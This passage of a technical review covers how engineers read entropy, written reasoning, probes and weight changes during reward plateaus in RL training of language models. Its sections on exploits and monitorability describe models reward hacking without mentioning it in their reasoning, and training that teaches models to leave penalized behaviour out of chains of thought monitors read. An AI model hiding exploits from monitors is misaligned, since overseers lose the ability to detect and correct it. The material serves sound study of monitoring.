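Grouping rollouts by method is closer to what engineers want to measure. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions with valid reasoning this way and checked the groups against human judgments. Trained models kept between 84% and almost 100% of the base model's effective number of methods, depending on the algorithm. Those that kept more tended to have higher pass@64, though the comparison covered only six algorithms at one model size and five at the other. The measure is undefined when there are no correct solutions. An engineer could group failed attempts instead, but variety among failures may be noise. Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints that Yu and colleagues examined.

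In runs that are earning reward, these measures often move together. Jin and colleagues found that entropy correlates strongly with the diversity of responses. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that both meaning and style became less varied during training. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), rewarding unusual solution ideas kept entropy higher than plain GRPO did for three model families. None of these results shows whether the measures also move together during a plateau, when rewarded solutions no longer drive the changes.

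### Reading entropy when every reward is zero

If every rollout in a GRPO run fails and the objective contains only the reward term, the weights do not change. Entropy then varies only because each batch contains different prompts and random samples. Steady entropy is therefore expected and does not indicate how close the model is to its first success. A sustained trend in entropy implies that something other than outcome reward is changing the model.

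If entropy falls, a format reward is a likely cause. Rollouts that all fail the task can still earn different format rewards, so the group produces an update. This update makes the model's answer format more consistent, which is useful, but it also reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-formatted answer. Plotting entropy separately for the reasoning and the final answer shows whether the loss of variety has spread to the reasoning. Repetitive text can also lower entropy, and an engineer can find it by reading a few rollouts.

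If the model's reasoning becomes less varied because it stops using approaches that might work, a first success becomes less likely. If the model only stops producing gibberish, the change may be harmless or even helpful. The entropy curve looks the same in both cases. Grouping a sample of rollouts from before and after entropy fell by method takes longer, but it shows directly what the model has stopped producing.

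An entropy bonus can raise entropy because it pushes probabilities toward a more even spread whether or not the model succeeds. The KL penalty can also raise entropy. It has no effect at the start of training, when the current model and the reference model are identical, but if a warm-up has since made the model more certain, the penalty pulls it back toward the less certain reference. *SSL4RL* (2025) attributes a late rise in entropy to this pull, although its runs were learning throughout.

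On a plateau, a penalty that pulls the model back toward its original version could undo the progress that makes a jump possible. In Sun and colleagues' HAS run, a long stretch of failures under such a penalty could have erased what the model learned in the warm-up. Engineers who want a penalty can use the warmed-up model as the reference.

Steady entropy is harder to interpret if a few groups are informative. Updates may raise entropy at some tokens and lower it at others, so the average can stay flat while the model changes. Comparing entropy token by token on the same prompts would reveal such changes, but it would not show whether they help.

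### Lead time and false alarms

For runs with near-zero reward, no one appears to have measured how long before a jump in reward the entropy changes. A calculation suggests that average entropy per token would give little warning. If success depends on one unlikely token in a 1,000-token response, the entropy of that choice rises from 0.008 to 0.056 as the success rate climbs from 0.1% to 1%. This raises the average for the response by only about 0.00005.

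Now suppose that success depends on ten choices, each correct about half the time. The success rate is again about 0.1%. When the success rate reaches 1%, each choice is correct 63% of the time, and average entropy has fallen by about 0.00035. The direction of the change therefore depends on the task, but the change is tiny in both cases. In one of Verma's search-agent runs, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, or about 0.0005 per step, which would be enough to hide either change in a single step.

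Splitting entropy by outcome, as Yu and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve this problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, successful attempts have a thousandth of the weight in the average, so the total is essentially the entropy of failures. Engineers can measure the few successes separately, but by then they have the success count, which is a more direct signal.

The closest thing to a test for false alarms is in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*. Plashchinsky (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on five short tasks, such as naming the color made by mixing two others. When only exact answers earned a reward, the reward stayed at or near zero for 100,000 attempts in all five runs. In two of them, entropy swung between nearly zero and very high values. In the other three, it was high for most of training or by the end.

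Entropy changed a lot in runs that learned almost nothing. These runs used an entropy bonus and a learned estimate of expected reward, both of which can change a model even when every attempt fails. The models had at most 774 million parameters, and five runs are too few to estimate how often entropy would be a misleading signal in a current GRPO run. Plashchinsky also tried a graded reward, and several of those runs jumped, but the paper doesn't report the lead time between a change in entropy and a jump.

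A proper test would need repeated runs of the same kind, some that jump and some that stay flat. DELTA provides suitable tasks, since HAS jumped after a warm-up and PREPEND did not. Researchers could log entropy and answer diversity on a fixed set of prompts, choose an alarm threshold using some of the runs, and measure lead time and false alarms on the rest. They would also need to compare the alarm with a simple count of successes, which is easier to compute and more clearly connected to the jump.

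## What the written reasoning shows

Every rollout contains a chain of thought, even if it scores zero, so engineers can still read the model's reasoning during a plateau, when almost no rollouts succeed. They look for habits that suggest the model is learning to reason, such as checking its work, and for signs that it is trying to earn the reward without doing the task. Most of the evidence on these habits and signs comes from runs that were already earning reward.

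### Longer answers and the word "wait"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made long, reflective reasoning famous as a sign of learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train it directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while responses grew steadily longer. They also describe an "aha moment", a sudden increase in the word "wait" when the model reconsidered its work. In their example, an intermediate version stops partway through an equation, notes that it is having an aha moment, and starts again.

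For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the same work, three experts drew up a list of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The total count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Accuracy on easier problems rose well before that. On the three easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, it quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Over the run, it rose from about 78% to 95% on the second-hardest level and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. "Wait" was therefore not an early sign of the gains on easier problems. It may have accompanied later gains on harder ones, but neither account includes a measured lead time. The run also had no plateau near zero, since the model could solve about half of the hardest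 problems from the start.

### Where "wait" comes from

Base models can show self-reflection in their responses before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to several base models and searched the responses for self-reflection using keywords and a language model. Nearly all the models showed some, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base may come from its training data, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

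In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the use of the word "wait" across 120 models and checkpoints. Eighteen of the models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens.

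| Run | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner, Qwen3-4B (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught to write "Wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

*The first three runs started from base models that barely used the word.*

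The last row comes from a test in which Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. The word disappeared and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767, while accuracy nearly doubled. An engineer who judged the run by reflective words or response length would have concluded that it was failing. Responses got shorter partly because 48% of them had been hitting the token limit and earning no reward. But "wait" disappeared almost completely even under a much higher limit.

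OLMo-3 began using the word "wait" before reinforcement learning, during a stage of training that included reasoning traces. Its developers' reinforcement learning recipe then multiplied the word's frequency, which peaked at 17 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900. When Kou and colleagues applied their own GRPO recipe to the same base model for 400 steps, the word became slightly less common. Counts from different sampling settings are not comparable, because the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" about six times as often at a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random.

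Kou and colleagues tested whether "wait" signals an error by giving OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and checking whether it soon wrote the word. The rate rose from 47.1% before reinforcement learning to 73.7% afterward when the steps contained an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% when they were correct. "Wait" was 2.4 times as likely after an error as after correct steps at the start, and 2.9 times as likely at the end. The model got better at reacting to errors, but each "wait" was only slightly stronger evidence of one, even though the word had become more than twice as common.

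A language model can make errors when it labels reflection. On a sample of 60 sentences, one judge model's labels showed the share containing a real revision falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during training. Labels from a panel of human experts showed it rising from 1.3% to 15.9%, and a second judge model's labels mostly matched the panel's. Engineers who plot reflection this way should check a sample from both early and late in the run, because a judge's errors can change as the writing changes.

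### Length growth from the training formula

The original GRPO formula can lengthen responses by itself because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its token count. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In a group of 16 with one success, each failure has an advantage of about −0.26, or about −0.0005 per token for a 500-token failure and −0.00005 for a 5,000-token one. Among correct answers, the bias favors short ones, but on a hard task nearly every rollout is wrong, so average length mostly measures the length of wrong answers.

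Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with a modified version, Dr. GRPO, while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. Length and reward rose together under both methods. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers further evidence that failures make responses longer. Training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

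Changing the algorithm may not remove the bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method whose formula doesn't include it.

Groups in which every response fails do not trigger this bias, but a few informative groups during a plateau may be enough to make wrong answers longer. Plotting the lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately helps once there are enough successes. Before that, dividing by a fixed number of tokens removes this cause of length growth.

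The prompt can also produce a misleading change in style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, but 0.0% when they wrapped the question in the template used for R1-Zero. A run with the wrong template may therefore score zero at first on problems the model can already solve. If its answers then become more orderly and its reward jumps, the model may largely be recovering an ability it already had.

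### Random rewards as a false-alarm test

A sign of learning should not appear when the reward contains nothing to learn from. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards, some deliberately useless. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
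| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin flip gives every response a 50% chance of earning a reward regardless of its content, so average reward stays near 50% however much the model changes. Shao and colleagues also tried a reward probability of 0.1% and reported similar gains, though at a different speed. On an ordinary plot, that run's reward curve would look like a plateau on a very hard task. When they set the probability to zero, the model did not change.

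The model's reasoning changed too. Before training, about 65% of its answers included Python code, which it used to think through the problem but could not run. Under every useless reward, this share rose to about 90% or more. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Anyone reading the rollouts would have seen the model switch to a more successful strategy, although the rewards contained no information about which answers were right.

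The switch to code explains only part of the 21.4-point gain. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and even raising it to 100% would have added only 11.5. The rest must have come from higher accuracy within at least one of the styles.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's cap on changes in token probability, which can favor the model's existing habits. Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that stronger models benefit in general, regardless of model family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. *Exploration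 vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes lowered performance.

The gains also depended on the model and the problems. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under useless rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable. New problems are therefore a better check on progress than a benchmark the model may have already seen.

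A change of strategy can distinguish informative rewards from uninformative ones in one model but not in another. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), correct rewards moved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model away from code and toward reasoning in ordinary language, whereas random and format rewards barely changed how often it used code. A decline in code was therefore a sign of informative rewards in that model, but an increase in code was not a sign of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

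Engineers can run the same test on a plateau. They copy the model, train the copy on the same prompts, and give its rollouts random rewards at the real run's success rate. If responses get longer or more reflective in both runs, the change does not show that the model is learning from correct answers. The prompts need to match exactly because instructions alone can have an effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome differed sharply with and without a mathematics instruction. When the success rate is low, the control also needs to be repeated several times, since a few chance rewards can determine which behaviors become more common.

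### Habits that predict later gains

Some reasoning habits do matter if the model has them at the start. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on the Countdown puzzle for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy improved. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

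Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether the habits caused the difference in the models' results, they first trained Llama on example solutions that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when every example reached a wrong answer, so the benefit did not depend on the solutions being correct.

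Length alone did not help. Llama reached only about 30–35% when the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length. Because the habit usually comes with longer text, a plot of average length cannot separate the two, but this control can.

The experiment is strong evidence that initial habits affect later learning, but it covers only two small models and one puzzle, and Llama leveled off near 30%, not near zero. It also compares models before training, so it does not show that an increase in backtracking during a plateau would precede a jump. Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate at about the same time.

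A model may still have a habit that shows up less often in its written reasoning. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A keyword count would fall even though the model was still searching. When Llama was taught with examples that combined four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking but reduced the use of subgoals and working backward.

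When the reward curve is flat, an engineer can check which habits the rare successes share. Suppose 50 steps have yielded 38 successes, and 60% of them contain backtracking, compared with 20% of failures on the same prompts. That difference is too large to be sampling noise, and it suggests that further successes will reinforce backtracking. It doesn't prove that backtracking caused the successes, but it is more informative than a change in the average over all rollouts.

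### Reading for exploits

Engineers usually look for reward hacking by having another language model, called a monitor, read the rollouts and flag suspicious ones. The monitor may see only the trained model's actions and final output, or its reasoning as well. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues as part of the evidence that access to the reasoning can improve detection. It also cites several studies, including 2025 Anthropic research by Chen and colleagues, which found that a model's written reasoning often does not match what determined its answer.

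A model can exploit a reward without mentioning the exploit in its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built tasks with both a correct reward and a faulty one that favored some other behavior, so they could label every hack automatically. They trained three models on three tasks with the faulty reward. As the models hacked more often, their reasoning remained a poor indicator of the hacking. They kept discussing the intended task in their reasoning while producing outputs that the faulty reward favored.

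An engineer who counted suspicious remarks in those runs would have seen little change as hacking spread. A mismatch between the reasoning and the output is a better sign in such cases, so the monitor needs to see both. (Whether the model would describe the exploit if someone asked it directly is a separate question.)

Yan and Hewitt's remedy does not require knowing the exploit beforehand. They collect rollouts with different rewards from across training, have a language model infer what is being rewarded, and use that description in further training. The models then discussed the faulty reward openly, and monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. If the reward curve were flat at zero, the language model would have few rewarded rollouts to work from.

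### Whether training makes reasoning easier to monitor

Xiong and colleagues measured how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning at different points in RLVR. Most of their tests add a hint to a question and ask the monitor to judge from the reasoning whether the hint affected the answer. The score is the share of affected cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of unaffected cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 70% and clears 90% scores 0.63, and flipping a coin would score 0.25.

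The experiments used two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 800 steps on several kinds of data. Monitorability usually rose quickly and then stalled. Averaged over both models, the gain in the first 300 steps ranged from 0.06 for science problems to 0.17 for exercises in following precise instructions. The next 500 steps added at most 0.09, and monitorability fell by 0.04 in the runs on mathematics. The early figures use the best checkpoint within the first 300 steps, so random variation between checkpoints inflates them somewhat.

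These gains did not depend on the model becoming more capable. The correlation between task performance and monitorability was weak, and it was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. Training the larger model on science problems made its reasoning much harder to monitor on code. The highest monitorability scores came from training on other subjects first, then on instruction-following exercises for 600 steps.

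The results for hard problems are the most relevant to plateaus. Xiong and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how many of 16 attempts the smaller model got right, then trained it on each set for 400 steps. The average monitorability score was 0.39 after training on problems it solved at least half the time, and 0.21 after training on problems it solved at most half the time. With the harder set, the score on mathematics tests was only 0.06. They suspect the model succeeded too rarely on these problems for training to make its reasoning more consistent.

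Even these hard problems had at least one success in 16 attempts, far more than a run with near-zero reward would produce. Monitorability may therefore stay about where it started on a plateau, without the early gain. Allowing longer responses also reduced the monitorability score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192. Engineers who raise the limit to rule out truncation may make the reasoning harder to monitor.

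A higher monitorability score also doesn't prove that the written reasoning determines the answer. As monitorability rose, the part of the network that produces the answer tended to draw more on the prompt and less on the reasoning. Since the hints are in the prompt, this shift alone could raise the score. As a check, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of a piece of reasoning and tested whether the final answer changed. The results agreed well with the hint tests for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

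Rewarding a model for clean-looking reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to keep doing what the monitor penalizes but leave it out of the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes rewarding disclosure, using a fixed model that judges the answer without seeing the reasoning and separately judges whether the reasoning includes what influenced the answer. Like a format reward, a disclosure reward can change the model even when no attempt solves the task, so engineers should log it separately.

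### What developers have found in their own runs

A model's reasoning can become harder for people to read as the model improves. DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a separate test in which a 7-billion-parameter model became steadily less consistent in the language of its reasoning during training. An extra reward for keeping to one language prevented this, while performance stayed similar in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms that grew more common during reinforcement learning.

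DeepSeek also describes reward hacking with a learned model that scored helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek's evidence is the gap between these two curves, not anything in the chain of thought. An engineer can make the same comparison only once a plateau ends, because both curves are flat until then.

Reading the reasoning could give an earlier warning if the model describes exploits that don't yet work. Suppose it tries an exploit in 1% of rollouts, and one try in a hundred succeeds. A step of 768 rollouts then contains about eight attempts, but a rewarded one appears only about every 13 steps. A monitor that catches 70% of attempts and wrongly flags 10% of other rollouts would raise about five correct alarms and 76 false ones per step. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, it would raise about eight false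 alarms per step, few enough for a person to read.

The engineer doesn't need to read the written reasoning at every step. If the weights don't change while every group fails, one careful reading early in the plateau is enough for that period. The reading is worth repeating after the first few successes, when GRPO begins to reinforce whatever produced them.

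## Activations and weight changes as signs of learning

Rollouts show only what a model writes, but engineers can also read its activations or compare its weights with its starting weights. Both methods could in principle reveal progress while successes are still too rare to count. Researchers have seen such hidden progress in supervised grokking, where they knew which mechanism to look for. Engineers training a language model on hard problems rarely know what to look for, and almost all published measurements come from runs that were already succeeding fairly often.

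### Reading the same inputs at every checkpoint

To track a skill with a probe, an engineer first collects texts that differ in a known way, such as solutions with and without an arithmetic error. The engineer runs the starting model on each text and saves its activations at a chosen layer and token, then fits a classifier to separate the two kinds of text, checks it on held-out texts, and freezes it. The engineer then runs each later checkpoint on the same texts and scores the new activations with the frozen classifier.

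The texts have to stay the same because training also changes what the model writes. If an error probe gives higher scores to rollouts from step 500 than to rollouts from step 100, the model may represent errors more clearly, or it may be making more of them. The number of errors in fixed texts can't change, so a different score has to come from a change in the model.

The same idea works for the model's output probabilities. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated reasoning traces with a base model, then measured the probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token in them. The probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily during training, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. Counting these words in new rollouts would have mixed this change with changes in the length and subject of the reasoning.

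A frozen probe's score can fall because the activations have lost the error signal or because training has moved the signal to a different direction. If the signal has moved, the frozen probe can drop to chance even though errors are as easy to detect as before. A probe refitted at every checkpoint can still detect the signal after it moves, but can't show that it has moved. Engineers who run both probes can tell whether the signal was lost or moved.

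While the reward curve is flat, a frozen probe's score on fixed texts changes only if the weights have changed. A rare success could cause this, but so could a format reward or a KL penalty.

### A flat probe in a run that improved

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tested whether RLVR makes arithmetic errors easier to detect in a model's activations. The study used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from steps 200 to 2,600. Over those steps, the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

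The researchers took problems that the model had solved, put an error into an early step, and let the model write the rest of the solution. The error was 3 added to a number, a swapped operation or a wrongly scaled result. They then used probes to look for signs of the error in the activations at a number in a later step that depended on the wrong one. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the margin of error on a single estimate. In a check on five checkpoints with more data, the scores were stable at 16 of 17 layers. At the best layer, AUROC averaged 0.983 and varied by 0.008.

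Bangera and Gupta also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones, to show that their method could detect change where it existed. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but were close to chance on the reasoning tokens. They conclude that RLVR changed how the model delivers its answer but not how it represents errors.

The flat probe score shows that errors stayed equally easy to detect, but not that the model kept representing them in the same way, because the error probes were refitted at every checkpoint on solutions that the model had partly written itself. The paper also suggests that an error detector trained on the base model should keep working throughout RLVR, but confirming this would require testing a frozen probe. The results omit the first 200 steps, and the run improved only modestly. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts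 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128.

An engineer who had used error detection to track progress would have seen none in 2,400 steps. The model could already do what the probe measured, and its accuracy improved for some other reason. The checkpoint probe has the opposite weakness. It responds to any difference between early and late training, including answer format, so it would probably score well even in a run with random rewards. A high score confirms that training has changed the model, but KL divergence can confirm that with less computation.

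A useful measure has to track something the model lacks at the start and needs in order to succeed. For the HAS puzzles of Sun and colleagues, that might be how much of the required color sequence a program has matched at each point on the tape. An engineer could give the model fixed programs and tapes and probe its activations for that number. The missing skill is much harder to guess in advance on less artificial problems.

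### Probes and features that did change

Results from probes on the language layers changed a good deal during training in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on four tasks, including crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. At the start and at ten points during the 150 training steps, they tested how well probes could read simple facts, such as the number of holes on a map, from the model's activations on a fixed set of images.

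Probe accuracy stayed about level in the part of the network that encodes the image. It rose in the middle language layer, from 80.6% to 93.3% for the frozen lake and from 47.9% to 63.6% for Sokoban. Most of the improvement in the language layers came within the first three checkpoints, or about 45 steps.

The early rise in the probes did not necessarily come before the rise in reward. The model already crossed the lake in 15.6% of games before training, and its success rate climbed steadily to 78.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the probes moved first, and they say the very early steps need closer study. Their closest case to a plateau is a card game in which the model won 2 of 128 test games at the start and 81% by the end. But that game also rewarded well-formed responses and penalized invalid moves, so the model could learn even from games it lost.

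The early rise also did not recur in a second model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the frozen lake, the middle-layer probe's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 85.0%, but only 1.1 points of that gain, or two of the 180 test images, came by the third checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning improved the model's answers to the image questions, but supervised training on 2,400 expert games did not, which suggests that the questions measure more than exposure to the task. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the gain to attention. When they made the untrained model attend more to the image, its accuracy at counting holes rose from 28.9% to 33.9%. A probe that responds to reinforcement learning but not to supervised training is a better candidate for tracking progress than one that responds to both, though the supervised comparison tested only the model's answers, not its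 activations.

Engineers can also use a sparse autoencoder to look for new signals without deciding beforehand what to probe for. This network rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained one with 24,576 features on the last checkpoint of a mathematics run, froze it, and applied it to checkpoints from other runs. Those runs had trained on easy problems (solved in all eight attempts by the starting model), medium ones (solved in some) or hard ones (solved in none).

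The study scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning. It then counted the features whose scores rose markedly in one run but not in the other two.

| Training problems | New features found only in this run | Average benchmark score (30.9 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1 |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9 |

Training on hard problems produced by far the most new features but almost no improvement. It also weakened the most existing features. An engineer who took new reasoning features as a sign of progress would have picked the worst of the three runs. The count of new features compares late checkpoints with early ones, so it mostly measures how much a model has changed and gives no advance notice of improvement.

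Some of the features that emerged in the run on all the data are easy to interpret. One responds to the sentence that introduces the boxed answer, and another to the phrase "we can write". An engineer could track both by counting phrases in the model's outputs. The autoencoder also came from the final checkpoint of a finished run, which isn't available during a plateau. An autoencoder from an earlier successful run on a similar task might work instead, if its features also apply to the new run.

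The study included training on 190 problems with no reward differences, which the starting model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates in this experiment. But the study measured only KL divergence, advantages and accuracy here, so the results don't show what happens to the features on a plateau.

The same study also used the features as a reward. When all rollouts in a group scored the same, the method ranked them by how active their reasoning features were. Together with a second change to the updates, this gave an average benchmark score of 38.4, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training. The gain is hard to judge because the study reports 37.6 for ordinary training in another comparison. An engineer who adopts the method can also no longer use the features to monitor learning, because training will increase their activity whether or not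 the model is getting closer to a solution.

### Fitting a line to the weights

Weight-based methods need no labeled texts. The clearest version is in Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. For each weight matrix, the software subtracts the starting weights from the weights at every saved step and writes each difference as one long list of numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, then finds the single direction v that accounts for as much of these differences as possible. The position along that direction at step t is

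c(t) = (weights at step t − starting weights) · v

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The software fits a straight line c(t) = at + b to the observed steps, reads off its value at a future step T, and predicts

weights at step T = starting weights + (aT + b) v

For example, if two weights have changed by 1 and 2 units after 10 steps, 2 and 4 after 20, and 3 and 6 after 30, the method predicts changes of 6 and 12 after 60 steps. The predicted weights form a complete model that engineers can run and test without training to step 60.

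Wei and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics for 500 steps. In most weight matrices, the line explained more than 98% of the variation (R² > 0.98). Using the first 15–20% of the steps, they produced models that scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training.

Longer forecasts were less dependable, as a comparison of two observation windows shows.

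| Model | Accuracy before training → after 500 real steps | Steps observed | Forecast for step 500 | Forecast for step 750 | Forecast for step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% → 71.5% | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| | | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% → 85.5% | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| | | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% → 88.5% | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
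| | | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Observing more steps helped the largest model and hurt the middle one, so an engineer has to test the forecasts to find the right window. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they drew a line through just two checkpoints. As they extended the line, accuracy rose and then fell. They got better results by alternating real training with extrapolation. One such schedule needed 180 real steps to reach an accuracy that ordinary training reached after 1,100.

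An earlier method, from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the leading component of each weight matrix's change separately at every checkpoint. Adding only these components, suitably scaled, to the base model recovered about 99% of the trained model's performance on average. Cai and colleagues then fitted a linear relation between the leading direction and the model's accuracy, with an average R² of 0.914, and used it to estimate which weights would correspond to the fully trained model's accuracy. A forecast from the first 40% of a GRPO run raised average accuracy from 45.3% to 49.4%, compared with 51.5% after full training. A forecast from the first 10% raised it from 39.4% to 43.4%.

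Cai and colleagues mention monitoring as a possible future use, but their forecast can't work on a flat curve. If accuracy is zero at every checkpoint, there is no relation between weights and accuracy to fit.

### How much a good fit proves

A straight line can fit weight changes well even if they contain no trend to predict. If each training step moved a network's millions of weights in a fresh random direction, the leading direction would still account for about 81% of the variation in the weight differences, and the position along it would fit a line with an R² of about 0.96. In one matrix that Wei and colleagues examined, the leading direction accounted for 81.4% of the variation captured by the top five, compared with about 84% for a random path. Their more convincing evidence is that the forecast models solved more problems, which extending a random path would not achieve.

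Wang and colleagues fitted a line to each weight separately, which is a stricter test. A weight moving at random would have an R² of about 0.44 on average. In their main run, over 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7. In supervised training of the same base model, the values centered on about 0.4. R² stayed high across 13 settings, including different model sizes, algorithms and optimizers.

Even so, weights can move in a straight line during an unhealthy run. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30%, yet the weights moved just as linearly. They also added random noise to the training signal in supervised learning, and the median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58 before falling again at higher noise levels. They argue that noisy rewards cancel out the finer details of each update and leave only a steady drift along the most common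 successful patterns. If so, an engineer can learn something about the kind of training signal from linearity, but little about progress.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the leading component of each parameter update over the first 10 checkpoints of a run, then used them to predict the next 5. In all four models they tried, the lines predicted more than half of the parameter updates worse than a constant equal to their average would have (an R² below zero).

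The two sets of results are compatible. A line can fit the past closely and still miss the next few points, and over a short stretch R² can be very low even when the errors are small. If the true values are 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 and the forecasts are 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, the slope is exactly right but R² is −1. Forecasts with small errors like these can still produce a good model, as Wei and colleagues' forecasts did.

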